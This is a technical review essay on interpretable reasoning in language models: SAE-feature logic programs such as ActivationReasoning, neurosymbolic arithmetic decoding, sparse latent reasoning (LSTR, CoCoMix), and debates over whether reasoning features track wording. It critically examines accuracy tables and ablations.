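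When the model reads new text, the evidence for a concept at a token is the concept's score minus its threshold, or zero if the result is negative. Some concepts, such as sarcasm, belong to a whole passage, so the method can also average the scores over all tokens before subtracting the threshold. Any concept with positive evidence becomes a true proposition, and from then on weak evidence counts as much as strong evidence.

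### The Golden Gate Bridge example

Helff and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence about a failed selfie "on the Golden Gate Bridge in SF, USA". The dictionary has concepts for "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" but none for the Golden Gate Bridge. The user supplies a rule:

Bridge and San Francisco and USA → Golden Gate Bridge

With made-up strengths, the calculation could go like this:

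- "Bridge" has one feature, with strength 1.4 at the word "Bridge". The threshold is 0.5, which leaves evidence of 0.9.
- "San Francisco" has three features with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At "SF" their strengths are 2, 1 and 0, so the score is 1.3. The threshold is 0.6, which leaves 0.7.
- "USA" has a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, which leaves 0.5.

All three propositions are true. The program uses forward chaining, which adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold and repeats until a pass adds nothing. The first pass adds "Golden Gate Bridge". If the user had also written "Golden Gate Bridge → landmark", the second pass would add "landmark" and the third would add nothing, so the program would stop.

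The conclusion depends entirely on the rule. A sentence about the Bay Bridge, which also starts in San Francisco, would satisfy the same three conditions, and the rule would identify the wrong bridge.

In the last stage, the method can steer the model towards a conclusion. For a concept with a single SAE direction *d*, the change to the activation *h* is

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ d / ‖d‖

The added vector is α times as long as the original activation. If α is 0.5, the vector added for "Golden Gate Bridge" is half as long as the original activation.

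### Results on logic problems

The main test is PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented creatures, which a model can't answer from memory. One question gives 23 rules, such as "Each lempus is a vumpus", and adds that Alex is a lempus. It then asks whether Alex is not fast. Five of the rules link up to give the answer:

lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

Each arrow is one "hop". Helff and colleagues used 500 examples to find the concepts and 2,000 new ones to test each number of hops. They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE after layer 23, and to Gemma-2-9B, with an SAE after layer 20.

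Two other tests use more varied language. In Rail2Country, which they created, a model reads about a train with three coloured cars and must name the country whose flag has those colours in that order. A harder version replaces some colours with similes, so that a red car is "painted like a tomato". ProverQA has everyday stories with facts and rules, and the answer can be true, false or uncertain.

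The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama and GPT-4o. The third column comes from an appendix and gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama when it wrote out its reasoning, with four attempts at each question.

| Test | Llama alone | Llama with written reasoning, four attempts | Llama with ActivationReasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 hop | 51.0 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
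| PrOntoQA, 3 hops | 50.8 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 74.4 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 hops | 50.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 91.3 | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 75.4 | 92.8 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 | 64.0 | 91.0 | 65.4 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 43.4 | 70.8 | 46.4 |

ActivationReasoning scored far higher than Llama alone, but Llama alone is a weak baseline because it is a base model without instruction tuning and had to answer immediately. Written reasoning closed much of the gap on the one-hop questions and clearly beat ActivationReasoning on both versions of Rail2Country. With Gemma, ActivationReasoning did better on Rail2Country, scoring 93.7% with named colours and 86.0% with similes, and it also beat written reasoning there.

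ActivationReasoning is much faster than written reasoning and uses far fewer tokens. It took 0.37 seconds per question on Rail2Country, while Llama took 1.65 seconds to write out its reasoning once. Helff and colleagues put the total for the four-attempt version of written reasoning at about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for their method.

The comparison models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and in these tests it answered without written reasoning. Newer models do far better on ProverQA. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scores 96.5% to 98% on the easy problems and 89% to 92% on the medium ones. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) used feedback from a formal proof checker to train GLM-Z1-9B, which is about the size of the models Helff and colleagues used. The model's accuracy on the hard problems rose from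 62% to 80%, well above the 70.8% in the table. Logic can still be hard for much stronger models, though. GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.6% on the main set of *HyperLogic* (2026), a difficult Chinese benchmark.

### Where the deductions happen

On PrOntoQA, the experimenters convert the 23 rules into formal logic and give them to the program. Llama gets only the question. The SAE features identify the concepts in the question, and the program, not Llama, carries out all five hops to work out the answer. Steering along directions that Helff and colleagues picked by hand then pushes Llama to write "True" or "False".

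This explains why accuracy hardly changes with the number of hops. If each hop had a separate 5% chance of error, about 77% of five-hop answers would be correct. Actual five-hop accuracy is 95.3%, about the same as for one hop. The errors must come from steps that happen once per question, such as recognising the concepts or steering the output. One should expect flat accuracy from a logic program, so it isn't evidence that Llama reasons well over features. If Llama had already been making these deductions internally, it should have scored well above 51% without help.

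Helff and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned models the same structured rules as text. Llama's accuracy on PrOntoQA was 48% to 51%, so having the structured rules doesn't explain the improvement. But the models still had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Another useful control would be to replace the features with a keyword search. PrOntoQA questions contain the exact concept words, so a program that searched for "fast" might do just as well.

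Rail2Country is better evidence that features can ground symbols, because a keyword search would fail on its similes. The word "red" never appears in "painted like a tomato", yet the method recovered about 93% of the implied colours with Llama and 91% with Gemma. The features must carry some of the model's knowledge about tomatoes. However, Helff and colleagues chose the colour features and other settings on validation data, and Gemma's features detected only 12% of the cars "like a banana".

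The same test shows that a correct deduction can still lead to a wrong answer. With named colours, the method detected every colour in Llama's activations, but Llama gave the right country only 74.7% of the time. It was right on 5% of the Nigerian trains and none of the Austrian ones. Gemma scored 93.7% with the same rules, so most of Llama's errors probably arose during steering. The listed rules are also logically incomplete. They define France as "blue and white and red" and the Netherlands as "red and white and blue", which are the same condition unless something else tracks the order.

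Steering needs careful tuning. On one-hop questions with Gemma, accuracy was 94% with α at 0.4 but only 33% at 0.2 and 34% at 0.6. The two lower scores are worse than guessing between true and false, so Gemma presumably often gave some other answer. The number of features per concept mattered just as much, with 38% accuracy for three features and 94% for seven. These results seem inconsistent with Helff and colleagues' description of performance as stable across a broad range of settings.

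The ProverQA test with Gemma used an α of 10. Under the paper's formula, this made the added vector ten times as long as the activation it was meant to adjust. At that strength, the method nearly determines the model's answer.

These experiments support the claim that a logic program can use features to identify which concepts a text contains, and that the program's conclusions can change what the model writes. This claim is narrower than the phrase "logical reasoning in latent activation spaces" might suggest. Helff and colleagues describe the approach as "explicitly imposing a logical layer on top of latent activations". To find out whether a model makes such deductions on its own, researchers would need to run it without the program and use ablation to test the order of its features for "vumpus", "shumpus" and the rest. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*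 (2026) is closer to that question because it builds a graph over SAE features instead of writing rules for them.

### The case for control and auditing

Helff and colleagues' main argument for the method is that a user can see which concepts were active and which rules fired, trace a mistake to one of them, and change a rule without retraining the model. These practical benefits could be valuable even if the model's own reasoning is completely different from these rules. For example, a company that wants to block a certain kind of output mostly needs a reliable detector and a clear policy.

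They tested this use on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm. Each rule has a single step, such as "terrorism → unsafe" or "self-harm → unsafe". Balanced accuracy at flagging unsafe text was 57.9% with the most strongly active SAE feature in each category. It rose to 73.4% with the method's single-feature concepts, 79.2% with five features per concept, and 83.0% with decision trees. Because the rules are so simple, the gain comes from better detection and has little to do with logic. The trees reached only 62% on misinformation, which Helff and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable SAE features.

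These rules also allow the kind of mix-up that Marconato and colleagues warn about. If the "terrorism" concept responds to ordinary violence, the verdict is still "unsafe", so the verdict doesn't reveal the error. Helff and colleagues use labels for each category, which reduces the risk, but an auditor who relies on the stated reason as well as the verdict should still check each category separately.

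Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, make a similar case for rules but don't use SAE features. They argue that SAEs are expensive to train and may not find the particular concepts a safety policy needs, so they train a classifier to detect 23 chosen concepts in a model's activations. One rule flags phishing when the model is creating content and also telling someone to click a link, telling them to hand something over, or dealing with personal information. An auditor can see which rule fired and which words triggered it. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider it a strength that someone has to spell out exactly what counts as a violation, since safety-critical uses need definitions that others can inspect.

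The record that such a system produces faithfully shows how the logic program reached its verdict, because the program applied the rules it records. If the verdict then blocks or rewrites the output, the record also explains that outcome. It doesn't explain why the model was about to write the phishing email, and it can be wrong about the final answer when steering fails, as with the Austrian trains.

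Helff and colleagues also acknowledge that people still have to write most of the rules, that the logic cannot express uncertainty, and that nobody has tested the method on open-ended reasoning. They suggest that language models could propose rules and that the method could extend to visual concepts.

### Decoding arithmetic and feeding back the answer

In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) of the University of Waterloo also use an outside program for the reasoning, but they give it a learned encoding instead of SAE features. They point out that an SAE is not guaranteed to find a separate feature for each digit of a number, which a program needs for arithmetic. They therefore train a linear encoder to turn Llama-3.1-8B's activation at layer 17 into a vector with a known structure.

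This vector uses two operations. Binding, written ⊛, attaches a value to a role, and addition combines the results. For the question "What is 920 mod 895?", which asks for the remainder after dividing 920 by 895, the target vector is:

first ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 2 + ones ⊛ 0)
+ second ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 9 + ones ⊛ 5)
+ type ⊛ modulo

The terms and their total are all vectors of the same length. Unbinding approximately reverses binding. To read the hundreds digit of the second number, the program unbinds "second" and then "hundreds", and finds that the result is most similar to the vector for 8.

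The program reads the type of problem in the same way and compares it with known types. For this question, the similarity to "modulo" is 1.03, above the minimum of 0.8 that Dhanraj and Eliasmith set, so the program runs an ordinary Python function and gets 25. A decoder turns the answer back into an activation, which the method averages equally with the original one before Llama continues. For integer division, which they left out of training, the best similarity in their example was 0.57, so the program wouldn't intervene.

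The method raised accuracy on modulo problems from 57% to 98%. On multiplication, where Llama had to give the last three digits of the product, accuracy rose from 0% to 97.5%, while written reasoning reached 20%. Accuracy was lowest, at 65.3%, on squaring a number and taking the remainder. Accuracy on addition barely changed, at 99.7%. In their November 2025 version, Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that the method solved 15.4 times more problems than written reasoning and fine-tuning. That ratio is inflated because the alternatives solved hardly any problems of some types.

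The multiplication result shows that information can be readable from a model's activations without the model making full use of it. At layer 17, the encoder misread only 1% to 2% of the digits, so Llama's activations held both numbers almost perfectly, but Llama still couldn't multiply them.

The encoder's performance also depended on how the question was phrased. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026), a follow-up with more varied wording, found that the linear encoder averaged 53.6%, while a small transformer that read the activations at several tokens averaged 93.1%. The larger encoder makes the method more useful but harder to interpret, because it could compute the digits itself instead of reading digits already encoded in Llama's activations.

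## The view that sparse steps should be trained into the model

Some researchers would rather train the model to build its intermediate steps from a few active features than attach an attribution graph or logic program to an unchanged model afterwards. The most direct attempt is LSTR, which modifies a latent reasoning model.

### How dense latent reasoning models learn

Latent thoughts are hard to train because no dataset contains the vector that should follow a question. Written reasoning is easier because each token in a training example is a target for the model's output. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) therefore sorts latent reasoning models by training scheme. Coconut, CODI and CoLaR each take a different approach.

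Coconut removes the words gradually. Hao and colleagues first train the model on full written reasoning. At stage *k*, they delete the first *k* written steps and put *k* × *c* latent thoughts in their place, where *c* is the number of vectors per step. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, give an example problem in which seven spoons cost $21 and the question is what five would cost. With *c* = 1, Coconut's training text for this problem would change as follows:

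- Stage 0: 21 / 7 = 3, then 5 × 3 = 15, then the answer 15
- Stage 1: one vector, then 5 × 3 = 15, then the answer 15
- Stage 2: two vectors, then the answer 15

The loss covers only the remaining text. In stage 1, the vector has to help the model write "5 × 3 = 15", but nothing requires it to represent "21 / 7 = 3". Hao and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because the model may find a better representation than words, but it can also make the vectors harder to read.

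CODI skips the stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out the reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. The total loss is

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

The first two terms are ordinary next-token losses. The third is the distance between the teacher's and student's activations at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", averaged over all layers. Training adjusts only the student's activations to reduce this distance. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, which would leave little of the reasoning in the activations at the colon.

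On GSM8K, GPT-2 small scored 43.7% with CODI, 44.1% with written reasoning and 19.1% when it answered directly. Llama-3.2-1B scored 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written reasoning. Training a model to produce latent thoughts does not guarantee that it relies on them. Aswal and colleagues tested for this reliance in Coconut and CODI.

CoLaR gives every latent thought its own training target. Tan and colleagues add up the embeddings of *c* consecutive tokens of written reasoning and divide by √c. Dividing by √c instead of c keeps the variance from shrinking when the embeddings are unrelated. For example, if two unrelated embeddings each have variance σ², their sum divided by √2 also has variance σ², while their average has variance σ²/2. A small network called the latent head learns to predict the next compressed embedding. It outputs a mean and a spread, so the model can sample several different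 chains for one question. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the chains that end in a correct answer, especially the short ones.

### The argument for sparse steps

All of these latent thoughts are dense. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, and all of them can take part in every step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, object that this leaves no principled way to tell which dimensions contribute to which part of the reasoning. Researchers could fit an SAE to the vectors afterwards, but its features would describe the computation without taking part in it. Madsen and colleagues similarly object that most interpretability tools are applied to models that weren't trained to be explained that way.

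Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how much such tools miss in a small language model. They trained the model so that only a few MLP neurons can be active at a time, which meant they knew exactly which directions it used. They then fitted a transcoder and an SAE to one layer, with the right number of features and the right sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a true output direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. Nobody knows the right settings for an ordinary model, so the match there could easily be worse. Building the features into the model avoids the need to recover them with a separate tool.

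### How LSTR computes a step

LSTR, short for Latent Sparse Transcoder Reasoning, puts a transcoder inside the reasoning loop. Its targets come from written reasoning, as in CoLaR. For each block of *r* tokens with embeddings eⱼ, the target is

z*ₜ = (1/√r) Σ eⱼ, summed over the tokens j in block t

If *r* is 2 and the embeddings are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the target is (1.41, 1.41). A chain of 26 tokens becomes 13 latent steps when *r* is 2 and 6 when *r* is 5.

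The model then has to get from its final-layer vector hₜ to the next input:

sₜ = Top-k(ReLU(W_enc(hₜ − μ) + b_enc))

ẑₜ₊₁ = W_skip hₜ + W_dec sₜ + b_dec

Here μ is an average that the model subtracts first, and sₜ lists the strengths of 32,768 features. Top-k keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and Wang and colleagues set *k* to 128. The next input ẑₜ₊₁ is the sum of two paths and a constant. The skip path multiplies hₜ by a matrix, so it is dense. The sparse path adds up the directions of the 128 active features. The idea is that one step often resembles the last, so the skip path can carry the predictable part and the features can add anything new.

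The training loss is

L = L(text) + β [L(error) + λ₁ L(skip) + λ₂ L(unused)]

- L(text) is the next-token loss on the answer and on one randomly chosen token from each block. It ties the latent steps to words.
- L(error) is the squared distance between ẑₜ₊₁ and its target, divided by the variance of the targets.
- L(skip) is the squared distance between the target and the output of the skip path alone, plus the constant.
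- L(unused) trains features that are rarely active to predict whatever error remains, so that they don't go to waste.

L(skip) affects how one should read the later experiments, because it teaches the skip path to produce the whole next step without any features.

### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained LSTR on GSM8K-Aug, an expanded version of GSM8K with about 385,000 training problems. The underlying model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they kept frozen apart from small added matrices. They also tested LSTR on three other sets of maths word problems.

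| Method | Average number of steps | Accuracy on GSM8K-Aug | Average accuracy on four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 21.4 | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Coconut | 6.0 | 23.1% | 27.6% |
| CoLaR, r = 5 | 4.6 | 26.8% | 41.7% |
| LSTR, r = 5 | 4.7 | 29.5% | 43.3% |
| CoLaR, r = 2 | 10.0 | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| LSTR, r = 2 | 11.4 | 40.2% | 48.4% |

LSTR did slightly better than CoLaR at strong compression and about equally well at mild compression, so the sparse path reduced accuracy little, if at all. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, LSTR scored 61.1%, CoLaR 58.5% and written reasoning 64.8%. Both latent methods fell much further behind written reasoning on MATH, a set of harder problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LSTR scored 10.9%, CoLaR 8.0% and written reasoning 24.1%.

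CoLaR may not be the strongest dense model to compare with. Wang and colleagues also list a reproduction of CODI that scored only 13.3% on GSM8K-Aug, but Shen and colleagues reported 55.6% for CODI with the same size of Llama and the same training data. The training setups differ, and written reasoning also did better in Shen's experiments. But CODI reached 90% of the accuracy of written reasoning with six latent thoughts, while LSTR reached 81% with 13 steps, so it is unclear whether sparse steps can match the best dense ones.

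LSTR takes about 141 milliseconds per chain, compared with 237 for written reasoning. It is faster only because it takes fewer steps. Each of its steps is slower than one in CoLaR, which by the same calculation needs about 114 milliseconds per chain.

### Removing features from LSTR

To test whether the features matter, Wang and colleagues removed the most active ones at every latent step. For comparison, they also removed random active features and, separately, individual dimensions of CoLaR's dense vectors. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K-Aug in percentage points.

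| Removed at each step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTR, most active features | −4.6 | −11.8 | −15.1 | −16.5 |
| LSTR, random active features | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| CoLaR, largest dimensions | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| CoLaR, random dimensions | +1.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

Removing random dimensions from CoLaR moved accuracy by up to two points in either direction, so changes of that size are probably noise. Removing LSTR's most active features has a far larger effect. These features clearly have a causal role, which fitting an SAE afterwards cannot guarantee.

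The comparison with CoLaR is not entirely fair, because ten features are 8% of the 128 active ones and each has a direction that can affect all 2,048 dimensions, while ten dimensions are about 0.5% of a dense vector. The comparison with random features is also uneven. All feature directions in LSTR have the same length, so removing the ten strongest features changes the vector more than removing ten weaker ones. A better control would change the vector by the same amount each time, for example by adding a random direction of matching length.

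### The dense path around the features

Wang and colleagues also blocked each path in a trained model with *r* = 2. Accuracy on GSM8K-Aug fell from 40.2% to 35.2% without the sparse path, and to 0.3% without the dense skip path. Most of the information passed between steps therefore travels along the skip path, and a chain made of LSTR's active features would leave it out.

The sparse path can do better than the 0.3% suggests. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without a skip path from the start, it scored 35.3% on GSM8K-Aug and averaged 47.3% across the four test sets, about a point below the full model. So 128 features can carry nearly the whole step when the model is trained without a skip path. The full model probably fails without its skip path because its features learned only to supply what the skip path left out. For someone who mainly wants readable steps, the version without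 the skip path seems more promising than LSTR.

It is strange that removing ten features lowers performance by 16.5 points when removing the entire sparse path lowers it by only 5. Wang and colleagues don't give the compression ratio for the feature test, so the two results may come from different models. The training loss is also a likely cause. L(skip) trains the skip path to come close to the target alone, while the features are trained to correct it together, so some of their contributions may cancel. Suppose the target is 10, the skip path gives 9, and two features add 5 and −4. Removing both features leaves 9, which is nearly right, but removing only the larger one leaves 5. If contributions do cancel this way, the 16.5-point drop partly measures how badly an incomplete set of features disrupts a step, so it overstates how much of the reasoning those ten features carry.

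Even without the skip path, a model's features would not show all of its reasoning. The vector goes through every layer of an ordinary dense transformer between one set of active features and the next, and later steps can attend to what those layers computed at earlier steps. LSTR makes the transition between steps sparse, but the computation within each step remains as opaque as before.

The labels are weaker still. Wang and colleagues name a feature by finding the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its direction. They call this "only a weak semantic probe" and leave systematic labelling to future work. In one example, changing an active feature early in the chain altered the later steps and the final answer. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which later features the early one normally activates. There is much better evidence that LSTR's features are causal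 than that they are readable or act in a particular order.

### Predicting another model's features

Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix) avoids part of the labelling problem by using features from a model that researchers have already studied. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) train a new model to predict features from a GPT-2 SAE alongside the next token. Many active features have little to do with the next token, so the team estimates how much each one affects GPT-2's prediction and uses only the most influential as targets.

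The new model gives every SAE feature a score, zₜ. It keeps the highest scores and compresses them into one vector:

ĉₜ = W Top-k(zₜ) + b

This vector goes into the sequence right after the token's activation, so the later layers receive h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on, and can attend to the concepts separately from the tokens.

A CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters matched an ordinary one after 21.5% fewer training tokens. The saving in compute is smaller, because the extra vectors make the sequence longer. In a 69-million-parameter version, predicting the features helped a little, and inserting them as well helped more. The model did worse when Tack and colleagues had it predict GPT-2's raw activations instead, perhaps because the SAE filters out noise. This is some of the best evidence that sparse features can improve a model as well as explain it.

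The evidence for interpretability is weaker. When Tack and colleagues strengthened a feature for web addresses, a CoCoMix model completed the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the" by naming a website, but they give only a few such examples. Information can also bypass CoCoMix's concepts through the dense hidden states, since every hₜ stays in the sequence next to ĉₜ. And the model learns to ignore some of the features it predicts, with 5.8% of them having weights close to zero in *W*.

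### Codes instead of features

Several designs from 2026 replace SAE features with a set of codes that the model learns for itself. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) average the activations of each group of four tokens and learn a vocabulary of typical averages. Their model, ConceptLM, predicts the next "concept" and adds it to the activations of the tokens it covers. It matched the largest ordinary GPT-2 model with 76% of the training tokens. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model with the same basic design.

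Liu and colleagues built ConceptLM for performance, and it offers little to someone trying to follow the model's reasoning. Its codes have no labels. The concept it passes on is a weighted mixture of all the codes in each part of the vocabulary, so the step isn't sparse even though the vocabulary is discrete.

In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a model reasons by choosing one code at a time. The codes are new tokens with no meaning, which Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, add to the model's vocabulary and train it to use. In their example, the model solves a problem about a car journey by writing "C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F" and then the answer. The method uses up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning and performs comparably on maths, instruction following and questions that combine several facts.

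During the first part of training, the abstract tokens can attend to a written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the abstract tokens, so any information it takes from the solution must pass through the abstract tokens' positions. In the first round, however, Ramji and colleagues choose the abstract tokens at random, so the activations at those positions must carry the information, not the tokens themselves. Later rounds train the model to choose its own tokens, but a reader still can't assume that the string contains the reasoning. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural language, and Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the tokens have meaningful uses. This pattern is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show what "BB" means.

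*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) presents a method meant to keep the codes readable. The method turns written reasoning into an image, encodes the image with a model designed to read text, and replaces each part of the result with the nearest entry in a codebook. The codes start out tied to written steps, so they are more likely to have a recoverable meaning than tokens chosen at random.

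### Sparsity in every layer

LSTR and CoCoMix add sparse features at one point in a dense network. Korznikov and colleagues instead made every MLP sparse in a five-layer model that they trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active at a token:

MLP(x) = V_out Top-8(ReLU(V_in x))

This MLP has the form of a transcoder, but it is the model's actual MLP, so there is no approximation error. A language model predicted neurons' activity from their labels with 87% accuracy for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

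The sparse model also has short feature paths within a forward pass. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off all but eleven neurons, the model kept 95% of that probability. Some of these neurons respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or to a named character, and later ones promote "eat". Reversing the hunger neuron and strengthening it fivefold made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 15 more prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

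In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide. But the dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per MLP, an eighth as many as the sparse one. Training can also make the connections sparse instead of the activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing just the smaller circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks.

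The best evidence on the performance penalty at larger scale comes from Steerling-8B, the model with a concept module before its output layer. Madsen and colleagues trained versions over a thousandfold range of compute and found that the module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the module takes up 4% of the parameters and accounts for 87.6% of the total magnitude of contributions to the output scores. That figure includes concepts without labels, so the share a person could read is smaller. The result is encouraging for interpretable training in general, but Steerling uses its concepts only once. A model that had to pass every reasoning step through sparse features might incur a larger penalty, and LSTR's results on MATH come from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

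## The view that reasoning features mostly track wording

Sceptics argue that many features with labels like "reflection" or "backtracking" respond to the wording of reasoning text. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check their work, so a feature that is active at that point could represent the decision to check or just the word. The dispute is mainly about features for kinds of reasoning step. Features for particular content are easier to separate from wording, as with the "Texas" features that were active on a prompt that never mentioned Texas.

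### Features near words of doubt and reflection

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, claim to have found features responsible for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model. They noticed that such models often use words of uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") and exploration ("alternatively"). They looked for words that are more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten that seemed to signal reasoning. Their measure, ReasonScore, then ranks the 65,536 features of an SAE at layer 19:

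ReasonScoreᵢ = (share near the ten words) × Hᵢ^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

Each share is the average strength of feature *i* divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all of them. A feature that responds equally to only two of the words has an Hᵢ of 0.30, which cuts the first term to 43% of its value.

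Galichin and colleagues examined the top 200 features by hand and kept 46. They then steered the model with each one at twice the feature's maximum natural strength. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The team ran further tests on the best nine and on a feature that shortened the model's reasoning. The table shows some of these results, with accuracy measured by majority vote over four answers.

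| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The gains are encouraging but small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the increase from 53.3% to 66.7% with the best of ten features is four more correct answers. Galichin and colleagues also used MATH-500 to choose the nine features, which biases the results on that test upwards. Longer reasoning can't explain all the gains, since feature 61104 gave the largest one while making the reasoning slightly shorter. However, the comparison is with no steering, not with equally strong steering in a random direction.

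Galichin and colleagues' evidence on where the features come from is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. They trained an SAE on ordinary text in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the SAE in stages. None of the 46 features were present at the start, and none appeared when only the model changed to the reasoning version. When only the text changed to reasoning traces, 4% appeared, and when both changed, 51% to 60% did. A simple detector for "wait" should have appeared as soon as the base model read text full of that word. However, the reasoning model has also learned when to write such words, so the features could represent an upcoming "wait" instead of the reasoning behind it.

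### Features for whole steps

Features chosen for their activity near ten words will almost inevitably have some connection to wording. RISE, the method Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, uses no word list. It splits written reasoning into steps, takes the activation at the line break that ends each step, and trains an SAE on these activations. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, an ICML 2026 paper, similarly argues that single tokens are the wrong unit for studying the direction of reasoning.

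Zhang and colleagues used a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 500 maths problems and a small SAE of 2,048 features. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or something else. The features most active on reflection and on backtracking formed visible clusters, although the two overlapped. The researchers averaged the directions of the reflection features into one vector *w* of length 1 and changed the activation at the end of each step:

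h′ = h + α (w · h) w

Setting α to −1 removes the component along *w*, and positive values strengthen it. On AIME 2025, the average number of reflection steps was 90.5 without steering. It fell to 73.6 at α = −1 and 58.6 at −1.5, and rose to 131.0 at 1 and 166.9 at 1.5. The same vector also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, so its effect isn't specific to maths.

These results show that the vector controls the model's style well, but they don't establish that it represents reflection. More than 80% of the reflection steps remained after the researchers removed everything along *w*, so most reflection doesn't depend on that component at the end of a step. They also made the change at the final layer, where it can only alter the scores for the next token because no later layer processes it. The vector probably makes the next step more or less likely to start with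 a word like "Wait", and the model then continues accordingly.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched for features that make the model more confident about its next token. Steering with them made "Wait" and "Alternatively" less common at the start of steps and cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, which is one question out of 30. Much of the reflection apparently wasn't needed to reach the answer. When the researchers adjusted the mix of three confidence vectors for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points with about 14% fewer tokens.

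### Suppressing the most active features

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, compared a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in two modes. In Thinking mode the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and in NoThinking mode the researchers leave the reasoning section empty. They trained a separate SAE for each mode at layer 13 and ranked features by total activation. The top Thinking feature, 4416, is active on phrases such as "Wait, let's see" and on intermediate calculations. The top NoThinking feature, 10770, is mostly active on LaTeX, the markup for mathematical notation.

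Suppressing any one of three leading Thinking features had dramatic effects:

- The amount of LaTeX fell by 30 to 40 uses per 1,000 tokens.
- The model put its final answer in the required box at most 10% of the time.
- Output became two to five and a half times as long, and more repetitive.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features. A simpler explanation is that removing a very active feature damages the model in general. A model stuck in a loop may never reach a final answer to put in a box. Suppressing other features with the same total activation would help distinguish these explanations.

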